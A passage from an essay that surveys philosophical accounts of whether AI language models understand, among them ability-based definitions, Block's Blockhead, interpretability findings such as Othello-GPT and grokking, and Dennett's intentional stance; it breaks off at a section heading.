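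Alan Turing thought that demanding proof of consciousness would leave each of us unable to say that anyone else thinks. Searle replied to a similar point that he was asking what it means to say that other people understand, not how he knows that they do. He was right that a requirement can be real even if it is hard to check. But the difficulty limits what supporters of the experience requirement can claim. If understanding requires experience, a person who is sure that chatbots understand nothing must also be sure that they lack the relevant experience, and needs a reason that doesn't already assume they fail to understand.

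## The view that understanding is an ability

The main attraction of the ability account is that we can test whether a machine understands something without finding out what it experiences. If understanding chess consists in being able to play it, explain a move and object to an illegal one, a few hours at the board can settle whether a machine understands chess. Philosophers were defending this account before there was any machine worth testing.

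Gilbert Ryle, who later taught Dennett at Oxford, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first thinking of a rule and then applying it. Thinking of a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required thinking of another rule first, nobody could ever begin. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle said that a boy knows how to play chess if he makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. He may be unable to recite the rules, and reciting them would not be enough to show that he can play. Ryle also distinguished skills from habits, which produce the same performance every time. A skilled climber, for example, adjusts to ice and loose rock.

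Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. The pupil might think of the right formula and still be unable to write the next number. Wittgenstein concluded that "understand" is closely related to "can". He also denied, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues note, that using a word properly requires a particular representation in the head. The difficulty he noticed is that a pupil can give right answers without having grasped the rule his teacher meant. A pupil told to keep adding 2 might do so correctly up to 1,000 and then write 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing that he was going on in the same way.

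Turing's 1950 test was about thinking, but he compared it to an oral exam, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. He imagined questioning a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Since anybody can memorise a sonnet, most of the evidence of understanding comes from the answers to the follow-up questions.

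### Statistics and "fake understanding"

In the best-known recent statement of the view, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) claimed that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He had told Google's LaMDA that he dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, LaMDA took "it" to mean the violin. He also told LaMDA a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them, and LaMDA said that Alice would look in the drawer. A critic may call this fake understanding, but Agüera y Arcas thought it unclear how anyone would distinguish it from the real kind, and he would drop the idea of fake understanding until someone can.

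A few conversations chosen by an enthusiast are weak evidence about LaMDA, especially since psychologists have published many stories like the one about Alice. But his claim about what understanding is doesn't depend on them. The weak point in that claim is the word "falsifiable", because someone who thinks that understanding requires a certain inner structure can say what would prove them wrong, which is finding or not finding that structure inside the machine. The charge of being unfalsifiable applies only to people who would not accept any test or inspection.

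Agüera y Arcas also quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She had learned colour words through language, as LaMDA did. With an ability account, we can specify quite precisely what she could and couldn't do. She could write about pink but could not have sorted pink cards from green ones. People who think that Mary learns something when she first sees red will object that this leaves out the most important part, because a simple sensor can sort cards.

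### A definition in terms of questions

None of these writers says how much ability understanding requires. In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham propose an exact standard. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its practical effects. They treat giving good answers as understanding itself, not just a sign of it.

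They start with a domain, which has four parts:

- a set of questions, Q, which they call the scope;
- a probability distribution over Q, which makes some questions count for more than others;
- a set of possible answers, including "I don't know";
- a scoring function S, which gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1.

An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system that gives the answer ans(q) to question q understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

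average of S(q, ans(q)) ≥ PG

probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0 ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7. RID is the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, for example 0.001. The second condition matters because someone can have a high average and still give ridiculous answers. Someone who gets nine sums in ten right, but on the tenth says that 7 + 5 is a million, has an average of 0.9, and few teachers would say that he understood addition.

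"I don't know" would be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1 but an excellent one to a famous unsolved problem. The scope should also include natural rewordings of its questions, so that a system can't pass by learning particular phrasings. Leyton-Brown and Shoham decided against setting RID to zero because people who understand a subject have occasional lapses, and no finite test could show that a system never has one.

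Someone might object that a person can fully understand a question without being able to answer it. Those who hold that understanding is an ability reply that this confuses understanding the question with understanding its subject. A person who can't answer any question about the Second World War may understand English, but doesn't understand the war.

### How many questions a test needs

Nobody can ask every question about arithmetic, so a tester has to sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a number of questions that is always enough. If a tester draws n questions independently, the observed average ŝ and the true average s satisfy

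P(|ŝ − s| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To get within 0.05 of the true average with 95% confidence, we set both ε and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005, which rounds up to 738 questions. If a system averages 0.76 on 738 random questions, we can be 95% confident that its true average is between 0.71 and 0.81, above a passing grade of 0.7. The number of questions needed is the same whether the scope contains ten thousand questions or infinitely many.

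Leyton-Brown and Shoham's appendix gives this bound without the 2 in the exponent, so their version would require 1,476 questions, twice as many as necessary. The slip doesn't affect their main results, which use the sharper Chernoff bound. With that bound, an average of 0.9 on 1,000 questions is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true average is at least 0.875.

Ridiculous answers are much harder to rule out. If a system gave them 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in n answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So it takes about 300 answers with no ridiculous ones to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb. At $10 per answer for human marking, that test costs $100,000, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the model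 changes.

Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask, which is a good account of why teachers write "explain your answer" on exams. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the system states a correct general procedure for multiplying. If it always follows that procedure, the tester already knows how it will do on the multiplication half. To estimate the overall average to within 0.05, she then needs to estimate the literature average only to within 0.10, which takes 185 questions instead of 738. To show that less than 1% of all answers are ridiculous, she needs to show that less than 2% of the literature answers are, which takes 149 answers with no ridiculous ones among them instead of 299.

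Leyton-Brown and Shoham openly state that it depends on two large assumptions. The system must have used the procedure it gives, and it must apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. They accept only exact procedures, such as a piece of code or an equation, because a fluent prose explanation may be worthless. In November 2023 they gave ChatGPT a puzzle about three events. B took place during A, while C began after A began and ended before B ended. They asked whether B or C began first, which can't be determined from the clues. ChatGPT explained step by step that B did, and when asked whether it was sure, it explained that C did.

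Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of 2023 and 2024 understood only very narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries. Their definition can be used to test newer models, but whoever applies it must decide which questions belong in the scope and what score each answer deserves. They also point out that understanding can be shown in ways other than answering questions, as when a dog obeys a command or a friend comforts someone in grief.

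### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a bolder conclusion with hardly any theory. They start from what they regard as the plain observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They then argue that anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean, and that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it and so has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and they argue that actions come with intentions, which come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They leave consciousness out of the book.

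Cappelen and Dever insist that this isn't an ability account, though it sounds like one. They treat good answers as strong evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in. They compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones could be innocent, but it is still reasonable to think that he did it. Likewise, they think imaginary machines that talk well but understand nothing show only that the evidence could mislead us, which we already knew.

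Their argument therefore depends on how good the evidence is. Cappelen and Dever say that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put the success rate well over 99%. People rarely mistake a refrigerator for something that thinks. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, fooled few people for long. In one transcript, a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four of the chatbot's sentences.

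That success rate comes from a world in which only humans could hold a long conversation, so it tells us little about how well people judge machines trained on human conversation. Cappelen and Dever see the problem, and reply that people don't seem to rely on a thing's outward form, since readers happily attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction. But those creatures have minds because their authors say so. The knife would be much weaker evidence if Jones were standing on a film set, and a system trained to write as people write is in a somewhat similar situation.

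### A claim of general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a related case. "By reasonable standards," they wrote, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent." Their standard is "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means abilities in many areas, including mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth means strong performance in each area, not just superficial engagement. They judge sufficiency by comparison with human beings, not perfection.

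In a reply later published in Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objected that the commentary treats people and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without adding intelligence. Showing that a machine was intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

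This condition is strange, because human behaviour would also fail it if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci can answer that humans don't need to meet it because we get the concept of intelligence from them, but then he needs a reason to apply it only to machines. It is also unclear how much the known mechanism explains. Knowing that a network predicts tokens doesn't explain why it found the error in one program and missed it in another. Cappelen and Dever pose a dilemma for such arguments. If the mechanism explains everything the system does, including understanding questions, then the system understands questions. If the critic leaves understanding off the list of things to explain, the critic has assumed the conclusion.

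Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, made a different reply to the commentary. He argues that engineers designed language models to produce the signs of thought, so judging the models by those signs is circular. A model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law. This circularity is a good reason to distrust easy tests, but it doesn't apply to every test. If a bridge stands up, its design is sound, even if a language model produced it. Salvaggio more or less grants this for programming, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes, but he thinks consoling a lonely person is different.

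In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) defends machine understanding with a similar comparison. He points out that nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts things, though once only people and animals did. It would be silly to say that the forklift behaves as if it lifts. So one can ask whether "understand" is more like "lift" or more like "grieve". Understanding a proof or a computer program seems closer to lifting, while understanding another person's loss seems closer to grieving.

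### Blockhead

The philosopher Ned Block published the main objection to ability accounts in 1981. In his thought experiment, a large team writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, and stores them in a machine. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, would converse as sensibly as any person for an hour. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the team.

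If he is right, two systems can have the same conversational abilities even though only one of them understands, so understanding would have to depend on how a system produces its answers. Blockhead passes Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test for any scope that fits into an hour's conversation, since their definition involves only answers and scores. They could accept that result. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, also denies that the internal details matter, arguing that a conscious, intelligent mind needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever structure supports it. But most people find it very hard to believe that Blockhead understands anything.

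A common reply is that nobody could build it. An hour's conversation runs to thousands of words. Even if there were only 20 sensible choices for each word, there would be 20⁶² possible conversations after 62 words, which is more than 10⁸⁰, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block knew that the table was impractically large, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold for imaginary cases too. Much of the reply still holds for real systems. If no such table could be built, then anything that passes a long and varied test in the real world must have a more efficient way of finding answers. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a laptop's drive. Millière and Buckner's evidence that models write new text and have limited capacity to memorise supports the same conclusion.

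A defender could build this into the account by defining understanding as a wide range of ability achieved with limited storage. That would exclude Blockhead, but the account would no longer be purely about ability, because storage is a fact about a system's internals. Chen, Grimm and colleagues mention one such mixed view, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression.

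### Which abilities count

A system that isn't a giant table could still be a large collection of shortcuts. It might store thousands of templates and rules of thumb, each good for one familiar kind of problem, and combine them well enough to write sentences nobody has written before. It would need far less storage than Blockhead and do well on ordinary questions. But it might fail on unfamiliar ones, like the pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1,000 and then goes wrong.

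Random sampling gives little protection against a system that fails on unfamiliar problems. If these problems make up 0.5% of a scope, and the system gives ridiculous answers to all of them but to no others, its overall rate of ridiculous answers is 0.5%, which meets a limit of 1%. A limit below 0.5% would catch the failure, but only if the scope included the unfamiliar problems. Researchers look for such failures by altering familiar problems, and recent results in mathematics are relevant for the same reason.

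Anyone who holds an ability account has to say which abilities count. Philosophers have proposed recognising examples, building scientific models and judging between rival explanations, as well as making predictions and answering what-if questions. If an account requires too few abilities, a pocket calculator would understand arithmetic, and if it requires too many, nobody would understand anything. The standard varies even within one subject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that we expect more arithmetic from a great mathematician than from a 15-year-old.

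We could reasonably use human abilities as the list, but this relies on the way those abilities go together in people. A student who can prove a theorem can nearly always check a simpler proof, so an examiner need not test both. A machine may be able to do one and not the other. Cappelen and Dever warn against treating such gaps as proof that there is no mind. They imagine aliens who decide that humans are mindless because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. Their point is fair about minds in general, but a machine's inability to identify which assumptions a proof needs still counts against the claim that it understands the proof, because that ability is close to the centre of understanding one.

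The choice of abilities also matters outside philosophy. Masley observes that people who deny that AI can really think usually predict that it will fail at new kinds of problems that require sustained reasoning. That prediction is about a range of abilities, and a test can prove it wrong. Someone who still denies that a machine understands after it passes such tests needs a different reason, perhaps one about how the machine gets its answers.

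## The view that understanding is a matter of inner organisation

Dr Decode preferred the program EQUATION to the table LOOK-UP because of what was inside it. EQUATION is easy to inspect because it consists of one formula. A language model has billions of weights that nobody chose by hand, so for a long time people who thought that understanding depends on inner structure could only guess whether a model had the right kind. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now try to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour, with some success.

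Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use these findings to argue that language models have several forms of understanding. They start from the philosophical idea that understanding something means seeing how it is connected. For example, someone who has memorised the names of forty underground stations and also knows which lines join them can find another way home when a station closes, while the names alone would not be enough.

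Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding, which differ in what the system connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects the many ways in which one thing can turn up, such as the name of a bridge, a description of it and a photograph.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things to one another in facts, and at its best keeps the facts up to date as the world changes.
- Principled understanding connects many separate facts through a rule that produces them all.

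They argue against the view that a language model only counts which words tend to follow which, on an enormous scale. Such a system would have none of the three.

### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

A layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and this list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for a property or thing. If there is a direction for furriness, a text about cats will produce points that lie far along it.

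A single unit in a network rarely stands for one thing. A network seems to store many more features than it has units, which it can do by representing features as directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes some interference, but this is limited because few features matter at any one time. A text about the Eiffel Tower, for example, seldom has much to do with quantum physics.

To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the activity of one layer using a much larger set of units. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of these units close to zero. The researchers then check which inputs make each unit active. Beckmann and Queloz report that a team at the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and found millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages,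 in photographs and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF".

The team then set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to bring every conversation back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the normal model replies that it is an AI and doesn't have one. The altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour and sweeping cables.

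### When an inner state counts as a representation

Philosophers usually want more than a striking demonstration, such as the altered model's answer, before they say that an inner state, such as the bridge feature, represents something. The sources suggest four tests.

The first test is specificity. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might stand for bridges, famous landmarks or San Francisco. The Anthropic team found that the feature responded most strongly to the bridge itself and only weakly to similar bridges and other local sights.

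The state must also have a causal effect, because a network can contain information that doesn't influence its behaviour. Researchers test for this effect by altering the state and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected from the state's supposed meaning, and the bridge feature clearly passes this test.

A representation should also help explain why the system succeeds. Amplifying the bridge feature is weaker evidence of this, because it made the model say false things. Beckmann and Queloz argue that at its ordinary strength the feature helps the model answer questions such as what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. That is very plausible, but a more direct test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model could still answer.

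Finally, a representation must be able to be wrong. A state that stood for whatever triggered it could never be wrong. On the theories of function discussed in connection with the grounding problem, a state is wrong when it responds to something other than what its function is to track.

Millière and Buckner show how a researcher could look for error. An English verb has to agree with its subject, so "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a network's inner activity whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose the network gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe classifies the inner state as "plural". The researchers can then push that state towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the verb now comes out right, the network probably produced the wrong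 verb because it had represented the subject as plural.

These tests matter because people are good at finding meaning in patterns. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a dispute over whether sparse autoencoders find the features that a network actually uses. According to the title of one paper they cite, the method can "interpret" networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A feature that looks meaningful to a researcher is therefore weak evidence of a concept, and the evidence is much better if changing the feature has the predicted effect.

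### An Othello board that nobody put there

A network can store a fact by linking features. Beckmann and Queloz describe how the weights in a single layer can link the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to a direction for being in San Francisco, so that activity along the first produces activity along the second. Training fixes these links, and keeping track of a changing situation takes more than fixed links. The best-known evidence that networks can do this comes from work on the board game Othello.

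In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Because all the trapped discs then change colour, a list of moves does not directly show the current position.

Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same design as GPT-2, only on lists of moves from the game Othello. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves very reliably. It could do this even in games with a particular opening move, although the researchers had excluded all of those games, about a quarter of the possible ones, from its training.

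Kenneth Li, one of the researchers, compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window listening to two friends call out their moves. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves. The friends find two sorts of seed on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the position on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

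To look for a representation of the board inside the model, the researchers trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which can only detect something that lies along a direction, did badly. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complicated probe may be computing much of the answer itself. With enough processing, someone could find the jet stream in the numbers of a climate simulation, and nobody would say that the simulation understood jet streams.

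A later study greatly reduced this worry by using probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Simple probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. It makes sense for the network to organise the board this way, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

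Both groups also changed the network's inner record of a square, as Li's friends did with the seeds, and the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is better evidence of representation than the bridge experiment, because the new behaviour was exactly what the altered board required. The inner record also explains the network's success, since telling which moves are legal requires knowing where the discs are.

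Millière and Buckner count Othello-GPT as having a world model in a minimal sense, meaning an inner representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides behaviour. They add that there is no evidence it plays out future moves to find the best one. In Dennett's terms, the network has the kind of inner information that a Popperian creature needs, but does not seem to use it to try out actions in advance. Planning would not help a network trained to make legal moves, because its training does not reward winning. The researchers who trained Othello-GPT also trained a version on championship games, and its choices depended on more of the board, including distant squares that did not affect whether the move was legal.

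### From memorising to a method

The clearest example of principled understanding comes from a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the equivalent of a clock with 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112. On it, 55 + 71 = 13, because the total of 126 is 13 more than a full turn. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

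The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen, so it had evidently memorised the answers. Thousands of further passes through the training data seemed to make no difference. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed shift "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

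Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the final network added. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour dial, where each hour is a turn of 30°. Adding 9 and 5 means turning the hand by 270° and then by another 150°. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so there is no need to subtract 12 separately.

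A network has no hand to turn, but it can store the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle for one step, which is 30° on the ordinary clock. For 9 and 5, the right-hand side is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. It is also the cosine of 300°, or 10 o'clock. The network therefore computes the sine as well, with a companion rule:

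sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which fits 60° and rules out 300°.

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. On a dial with 113 positions, however, one step is only about 3°, so the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by using five dials at once, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. On the fastest, one step is a turn of about 166°, and a neighbour of the right answer scores −0.97. The network adds up the scores from all five dials, and the right answer has the highest total because only it gets the top score on every dial.

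Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. When they kept only the five frequencies, the network's error fell by 70%. When they removed only those five, the network did no better than guessing. These results are hard to explain unless the network was adding in this way.

They could also explain why the shift came so late. Besides the penalty for wrong answers, training included a penalty for large weights. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes more total weight than using a single method that covers them all, so this penalty slowly favoured the method. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with the five frequencies alone, and saw the method develop between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The network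 never made the shift without the weight penalty or something similar, and with enough training data there was no delay.

The network began as something like LOOK-UP and became something like EQUATION. A full table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answer as the finished network to every question the network can receive. If the network understands something that the table doesn't, the difference can't be in their answers, which is a good reason to take the inner-structure account seriously.

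The middle of training is a problem for a simple version of the account, though, because the right structure was largely in place well before 9,400 passes, when the network still got most new sums wrong. Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a person's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but the person regularly misapplies it. A defender of the account should say that the structure has to determine the system's answers, at least most of the time.

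Later work has found similar methods for other tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks that had learned to multiply on a dial did so by turning multiplication into addition. On a dial with seven positions, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (because 27 is 6 more than three full turns). Adding the exponents multiplies 2 by 6, giving 3⁵, which is 243, or 5 on the dial. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on the dial.

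Earlier researchers thought the method for multiplication was much messier because they had analysed it with mathematics suited to addition. Researchers had a similar problem with Othello when they looked for "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours". A failed search for structure is therefore weak evidence that there is none. But researchers who keep changing what they look for will eventually find a pattern in almost anything, which is another reason to insist on experiments that alter the network.

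### Rules of thumb

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and they seem to learn it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave problems such as "226 − 68 =" to four models, the newest from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 family. To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted.

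This led them to a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, which accounted for 96% of the performance of one of the Llama models on these problems. In the layers that produced the answer, about 200 units per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for each kind of problem. Most of these units implemented simple rules of thumb. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. The model produced the right answer, 158, because many unrelated rules each raised its probability a little. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important units as rules of this kind, and concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method or memorised answers.

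This is a problem for anyone who cites the clock network to show that language models understand arithmetic. However, rough rules can sometimes combine into a sound method. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a later model, Claude 3.5, adds 36 and 59. One part estimates that the total is around 92, while another works out that the last digit is 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method always works if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, although estimating that closely is harder for longer numbers.

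So it also matters whether a model's rules of thumb fit together well enough to cover new cases. The study by Nikankin and colleagues can't settle that for arithmetic in general, because they looked for the circuit using small-number problems that the models got right. The models also had to answer at once, without writing out any working.

Even Othello-GPT, the standard example of a network with an orderly internal model of its world, relies on many local rules. One rule updates particular squares only when somebody plays on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Near the end of a game, when few moves remain, the network also seems to rely less on its record of the board. The researchers suggested that simpler shortcuts may take less computation at that stage.

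Beckmann and Queloz accept all this, and call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some amount to understanding, while others are memorised phrases or crude shortcuts. They run at the same time with little central control, and a mechanism that amounts to understanding can be overridden by others. For example, researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the form of a logical argument, but the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are silly, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions. This is because other mechanisms respond to the content and override the circuit.

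Millière and Buckner note that people make the same kind of mistake. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ in being able to notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. Much of their evidence concerns how a model produces a single token, so it applies less to models that write out and check long chains of reasoning before they answer.

If Beckmann and Queloz are right that models use a mixture of principles and shortcuts, it is more useful to ask which mechanisms produce a model's answers to a given kind of problem than to ask whether it understands arithmetic. Researchers can make some progress on this by altering the model. In one study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, removing the weights that mattered only in special cases made a model much worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but left most of its logical reasoning intact. The answers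 alone don't provide this kind of evidence, because a correct answer looks the same whether it came from a principle or from shortcuts.

### From small networks to large ones

Nanda and colleagues warned that their network was tiny and solved its one task with one circuit, yet analysing it still took a lot of manual work. Their training conditions also favoured a neat solution, because they trained the network repeatedly on the same few thousand sums and used a weight penalty that discouraged memorising. A large language model can contain an enormous number of mechanisms, and Beckmann and Queloz think its training does little to limit them.

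Even small networks do not always learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different circuits for the same addition task when they changed the training settings, though, judging by its title, the paper argues that these circuits share a common algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), however, found both the delayed shift and the trigonometric method in a quite different kind of network, one that generates images.

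There is also some direct evidence from large models. Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that it is nearing the end of a line by rotating an inner representation of how many characters it has used. This shows that circuits as elegant as the clock can form in a commercial language model. It is much less clear how much of such a model's behaviour depends on them, because researchers publish the circuits they manage to understand.

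### Whether the clock circuit understands addition

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit for modular addition meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on truths about angles, brings thousands of sums under one rule, and gives the right answer in new cases.

Dennett's examples suggest a different verdict. If someone moves the hand of a kitchen clock forward nine hours from 12 and then another five, it will point to 2, and nobody thinks the clock understands addition. Unlike the clock, the network got its method from training rather than a designer, but the caddis fly's sieve came from natural selection, and Dennett did not conclude that the larva understands sieves. The network's method works because of a theorem in trigonometry, which, as far as anyone has found, the network uses without representing it as a reason for anything. Training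 kept the circuit because it gave right answers with small weights, so the theorem looks much like a free-floating rationale. It was Nanda and colleagues who grasped that rationale, much as a biologist grasps what the sieve is for.

Woodward's what-if questions support the same conclusion. To use EQUATION on the Moon, we change one number. But we can't ask the clock network what would happen on a dial with 114 positions, because the number 113 is built into its list of inputs and into the size of the steps on all five dials. The researchers would have to train a new network, whereas a student who had understood the method would change the size of the step.

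Beckmann and Queloz partly anticipate this. They call what the circuit has *crystallised* understanding, which stays fixed after training, and contrast it with *fluid* understanding, which would let a system find a new principle when it meets a new sort of problem. They count both as understanding. That is defensible if we are specific about what the network understands. It plausibly understands how to add on a dial with 113 positions, but it is very unlikely to understand why the method works.

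None of this refutes the inner-structure account, because its defenders can ask for more structure. They could require a system to represent its method as well as carry it out, and to use that representation to explain, check and adapt the method. Dennett could agree, since he thought comprehension consists of uncomprehending parts in the right arrangement, and a circuit like the clock might well be one of those parts. Researchers looking for the rest of the arrangement would need to find a model that adds on one dial and can explain what must change for another. They would then have to show that altering the same inner state changes both the model's sums and its explanation.

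## The view that a system understands if it is best interpreted as understanding

Interpretationists think we can learn what beliefs are from how people ordinarily work out what others believe and want, which requires no knowledge of the brain. On their view, a system has the beliefs it is best interpreted as having, and it understands something if the best interpretation of its behaviour must include that understanding. Ability accounts also rely on behaviour, but they measure how well a system does at some range of tasks, while interpretationists look for a set of beliefs and aims that makes sense of everything the system does. Dennett's version of interpretationism is the best known.

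### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and have just attacked its queen with a defended pawn. Dennett distinguished three stances you could take to predict its next move.

To take the physical stance, you treat the computer as a physical object and predict its move from the laws of physics. You would need to know the state of every transistor and follow billions of changes in voltage until the move appeared on the screen. In principle this works for anything, but nobody could finish the calculation during the game. The physical stance is still the right one for predicting what happens when someone unplugs the computer.

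To take the design stance, you assume the computer works as its designers intended. You can then predict that clicking "new game" will reset the pieces, without knowing anything about the chips. If you had the program's code, you could in principle also follow its search by hand, listing the legal moves, looking several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, but a strong program examines too many positions for this to be practical.

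To take the intentional stance, you treat the program as a rational player that knows the rules, can see the board and wants to win. Such a player would save its queen unless it had a better move, such as checkmate, so you predict that the queen will move. This takes a few seconds and works even if you have never seen the code. But you may not be able to predict which square the queen will go to, and the method fails if the program plays badly.

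You work out what a system ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and what it ought to want, given its needs. You then predict that it will act rationally. *Large Language Models* (Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone running towards a bus stop, who presumably wants to catch the bus and so may wave at the driver.

Dennett added that we should take the intentional stance only when we couldn't feasibly get the same predictions from the other two stances, and that we should attribute beliefs no more detailed than the predictions require. The philosopher Keith Frankish applies this rule of parsimony to chatbots in an essay discussed below. Dennett held that if the stance reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system really is a believer.

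### Real patterns

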